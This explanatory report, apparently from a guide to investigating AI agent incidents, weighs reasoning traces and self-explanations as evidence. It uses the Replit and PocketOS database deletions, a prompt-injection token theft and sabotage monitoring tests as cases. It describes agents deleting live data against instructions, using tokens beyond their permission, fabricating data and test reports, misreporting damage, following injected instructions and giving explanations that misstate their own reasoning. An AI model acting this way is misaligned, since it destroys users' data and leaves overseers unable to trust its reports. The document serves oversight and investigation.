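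Later models may leave investigators less written reasoning to examine. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were concerned about Astra's looped architecture, in which a model repeatedly passes its internal calculations through the same layers before it writes anything. They were less worried about Astra's own traces than about other companies extending the technique until people could not understand models' reasoning at all.

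### Weighing a stated reason against silence

The acknowledgement rate lets an investigator estimate how much a trace should change their view of a suspected cause. Let *f* be the probability that the reasoning names a passage if the passage caused the action, and *g* the probability that it names the passage if it did not. Then:

odds after a mention = odds before × *f* ÷ *g*

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *g*)

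Suppose an investigator starts with a 50 percent suspicion that the hidden instruction caused the theft, and that *g* is 10 percent. Both figures are invented. The first two values of *f* below are Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate in the Anthropic study and roughly the average in Young's. The third is an assumed value for an action that requires extensive reasoning:

| *f* | Suspicion after a mention | Suspicion after silence |
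|---|---|---|
| 25% | 71% | 45% |
| 70% | 88% | 25% |
| 95% | 90% | 5% |

A mention supports the causal link in every row. Silence is almost no evidence against it in the first row but strong evidence against it in the third. Some agents, however, describe nearly everything they read, which raises *g*. If *g* is as high as *f*, a mention does not support the link. A sentence in which the agent adopts the instruction as part of its task is therefore better evidence than one that merely notes it.

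If the GitLab agent wrote such a sentence, the investigator should confirm that the issue was already in its context and that the agent's later actions match the instruction, for example by using the same outside address. The OpenAI agent's reasoning holds up well under this kind of check, because other records support its statements that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part.

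If the agent gives a different reason, such as that the user will need a token later, the investigator should check whether the user's request supports it and test both explanations with reruns. These checks are necessary because in Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5, what the agent wrote about its situation changed far more than its actions did.

If the trace is empty or doesn't mention the cause, the investigator has to rely on the context and the actions. In the GitLab theft, the outside address would still link the agent's web request to the hidden instruction. In OpenAI's sabotage tests on Astra, monitors with access to the agent's actions detected far more sabotage than those with access only to its reasoning.

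## Whether an agent's explanation after the event can be trusted: the Replit deletion

When an agent does harm, its user often asks it why. The agent's answer is a self-explanation. Unlike a reasoning trace, a self-explanation comes after the action, so it cannot have influenced what the agent did.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which also hosted the app and its database. He told the agent to stop making changes, but on 18 July he announced that it had deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. He posted many of the agent's replies on X.

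### The agent's statements and the other evidence

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* gives one of Lemkin's questions: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent answered that it had, and went on to make several other claims:

| Agent's statement | Other evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the production database | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it | True |
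| It had instructions to change nothing without permission | Lemkin's account | Probably true |
| It had destroyed every version of the database, so recovery was impossible | A rollback restored the data | False |
| It had destroyed months of work | Lemkin had spent about nine days on the app | Exaggerated, unless it counted earlier work on the data |
| It "panicked" when database queries came back empty | None published | Unverified |

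Lemkin at first believed the data was gone. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his later post: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both accounts could be roughly true if he used Replit's rollback tool.

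Missing information would explain the agent's false claim about recovery more simply than deception, which is how SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* describes it. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Masad said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. An agent with no information about rollbacks can still write a confident answer about them. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025) points out that Replit's public documentation already stated that a rollback covers database changes, so Lemkin could have checked the agent's answer.

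An investigator would need the documentation as it stood in July 2025. A later edition of Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says that a rollback does not change the database by default and that restoring a production database requires a separate procedure. Someone who read only that edition might conclude that the agent had been nearly right.

The rollback may also have destroyed evidence. According to the documentation that The Stack quotes, a rollback also reverts the agent's conversation context. If that happened here, the rollback that disproved the agent's claim also removed text that could have helped explain the deletion. Saving a copy of the conversation before restoring anything would preserve that text.

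The agent's own reports are not reliable evidence of what it did. Lemkin complained that it had been inventing data and test reports before the deletion, and The Register describes a database it had filled with 4,000 fictional people. Investigators would need logs that the agent could not write to, such as the database host's record of each command.

### What caused the Replit deletion

The best-supported causal factor is the shared database, which made the deletion possible. SaaStr reports that the development and production versions of the app both used it, so a command issued during development could destroy live data. Masad responded by separating the development and production databases. With separate databases, the same command would have reached only the development copy.

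No one yet knows why the agent issued the command. Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* quotes the agent's stated reason: "I saw empty database queries. I panicked instead of thinking." Investigators could use database logs to confirm that queries returned nothing shortly before the deletion, but not that the agent panicked. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot check whether something else in the context led to the command.

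Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV (2025). On a page last reviewed on 11 June 2026, AI Investigations still listed the case as having no published investigation.

### The PocketOS deletion

A similar case on 24 April 2026 produced an even more detailed admission. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it encountered mismatched credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the database. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it also allowed deletions.

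When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked or read Railway's documentation. It added, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane called this "the agent on the record, in writing".

Part of the admission is weaker than it looks. The agent quoted a rule from its instructions that forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands", but git is software for tracking versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The agent extended the rule by analogy, writing that deleting a database was far worse. Crane writes that the quoted rules are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own project rules, but an investigator would have to read the full text of both to know whether any rule covered this action.

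Railway's evidence concerns a different part of the chain of events. Abdelwahab's article for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the company hosted the database and reproduces the same deletion command that Crane published. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Railway's explanation that its API carried out deletions immediately, with no way to undo them, although customers who deleted something through its website had 48 hours to reverse it.

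Railway's account shows how one command could delete the database, but Railway could not see why the agent sent it. The agent's admission gives a reason but no proof, so neither account establishes what triggered the command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot itself. A trace from Cursor or Anthropic might show what did, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company.

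The agent also called the deletion irreversible, and Crane at first believed his newest usable backup was three months old. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. As in Lemkin's case, the first statements about the damage were too pessimistic, but this time Crane was wrong as well as the agent.

### Why a later answer is different evidence

A model does not replay its earlier run when someone asks about it. It composes a new answer from the text now in its context, so the value of the answer depends on where the investigator asks. AI Investigations distinguishes three places:

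- **The original session:** the context may still hold the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. Compaction may have removed some of them, and the harness may not have kept the earlier reasoning.
- **A reconstruction:** investigators load a saved copy of the context into the same model. They can question many copies without changing the original.
- **A clean session:** the model has no record of the run. Its answer can show only what it considers a plausible reason for such an action.

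The Stack reports that Lemkin's agent used both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Even in the original session, one model might have issued the command and the other explained it, so an investigator should check which model produced each message.

The question put to an agent also becomes part of its context. Lemkin's question already mentioned the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze, so the agent could agree with all three without consulting anything else. Yue's question to her OpenClaw agent also contained its own answer. When Lemkin asked his agent to rate the severity of what it had done, it gave itself 95 out of 100 on an undefined scale. He had also asked it to write an apology letter to Replit's support staff. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke argues that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a bad idea. For an investigator, the problem is that demanding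 remorse tends to produce remorseful text whether or not the agent was at fault.

AI Investigations advises responders to secure the evidence before asking an agent why it acted, and to treat its answers as "artifacts, not testimony". Once they have a copy of the session, they can start with a request whose answer they can check against the log, such as "List every command you ran on the database, with its result."

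Investigators can also measure how much a question's wording affects the answer. Suppose they ask 40 copies of a session "What led to the deletion?" and 6 mention panic, then ask 40 fresh copies "Did you panic?" and 34 agree. Most of those 34 agreed because the question suggested panic. As a control, investigators can ask about something the agent never did. If many copies explain why they emailed the customers when they sent no email, their explanations of real actions deserve little weight.

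### What experiments show about self-reports

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their answers. In a well-known example from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, another worked out that its last digit was 5, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in schools: adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. This single case doesn't show how often models' explanations are wrong, but it does show that a correct answer doesn't prove the accompanying explanation is accurate.

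Later work suggests the position paper's claim is too absolute. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey of Anthropic recorded a model's internal activity associated with a concept, added that activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Because he knew which concept he had added, he could check the answer. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials, and it rarely claimed to notice one when he had added nothing.

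Another of Lindsey's tests is closer to an investigator's problem. He put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also planted the matching concept in the model's earlier internal activity, it more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a false reason for it. The answer therefore depended partly on the model's earlier internal state and not just on the visible text, but Lindsey had created the intention that the model reported.

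OpenAI has tried to improve self-reports through training. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), it describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a report after each answer, listing its instructions and whether it followed them. OpenAI rewarded this report only for honesty, and an admission did not reduce the reward for the main answer. Averaged over tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it in 4.4 percent of cases.

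The 4.4 percent is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model broke instructions in 20 percent of cases, it failed to confess 22 percent of its violations. A model is also unlikely to confess a violation it has failed to recognise. The training concerns whether a model broke a rule, which is easier to check than why it did so. The Replit and PocketOS agents ran on Claude models, so OpenAI's result is no reason to trust what they wrote.

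### Turning an explanation into a test

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues for using self-explanations. It defines an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. In the test, an observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question. If the explanation improves predictions, it contains information about the model's behaviour. The paper reports that self-explanations do improve predictions, but they could do so even if the model had not observed its own workings.

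An investigator can adapt this to the PocketOS agent. If the agent deleted the volume because it assumed the deletion would affect only staging, correcting that assumption should prevent many of the deletions. The investigator would restart the run just before the deletion, using a simulated copy of Railway, and add a note that the volume also holds production data. If the agent deletes the volume in 20 of 50 runs without the note and 2 of 50 with it, that supports the explanation. If it still deletes the volume in 19 of 50 runs with the note, the assumption probably made little difference. As a control, a third group of runs should include a harmless note of similar length.

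Investigators can also have someone other than the agent write the explanation, so that they don't rely on the agent's account of its own conduct. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) generates explanations from the record of a run and has people check a sample against human-annotated traces. Such explanations can still be wrong about the cause.

The corroboration an investigator needs depends on the kind of claim:

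| Kind of claim | Example | Corroboration needed |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | It deleted the production database | The tool call, and the host's log of the command |
| How much damage it did | It destroyed every version | A recovery attempt by someone with access to the backups |
| What it failed to do | It never read the documentation | A complete trace with no such reading in it |
| What instructions it had | A rule forbade the deletion | The system prompt, project rules and user's messages as they stood |
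| What it assumed | The deletion would affect only staging | Reasoning written before the call, and reruns that correct the assumption |
| What prompted the action | Empty query results | Those results in the log before the deletion, and reruns in which the queries return data |
| What it felt | It panicked | None available; look for a testable claim behind the word |

Lemkin's agent said it "panicked" when its queries returned empty results. This can be tested as a claim that the empty results led it to run the deletion without first checking why they were empty. Replit's logs might show the order of the commands and whether the agent ran any check between the queries and the deletion. If the queries returned data, or came back empty only after the deletion, the agent's explanation would be false.
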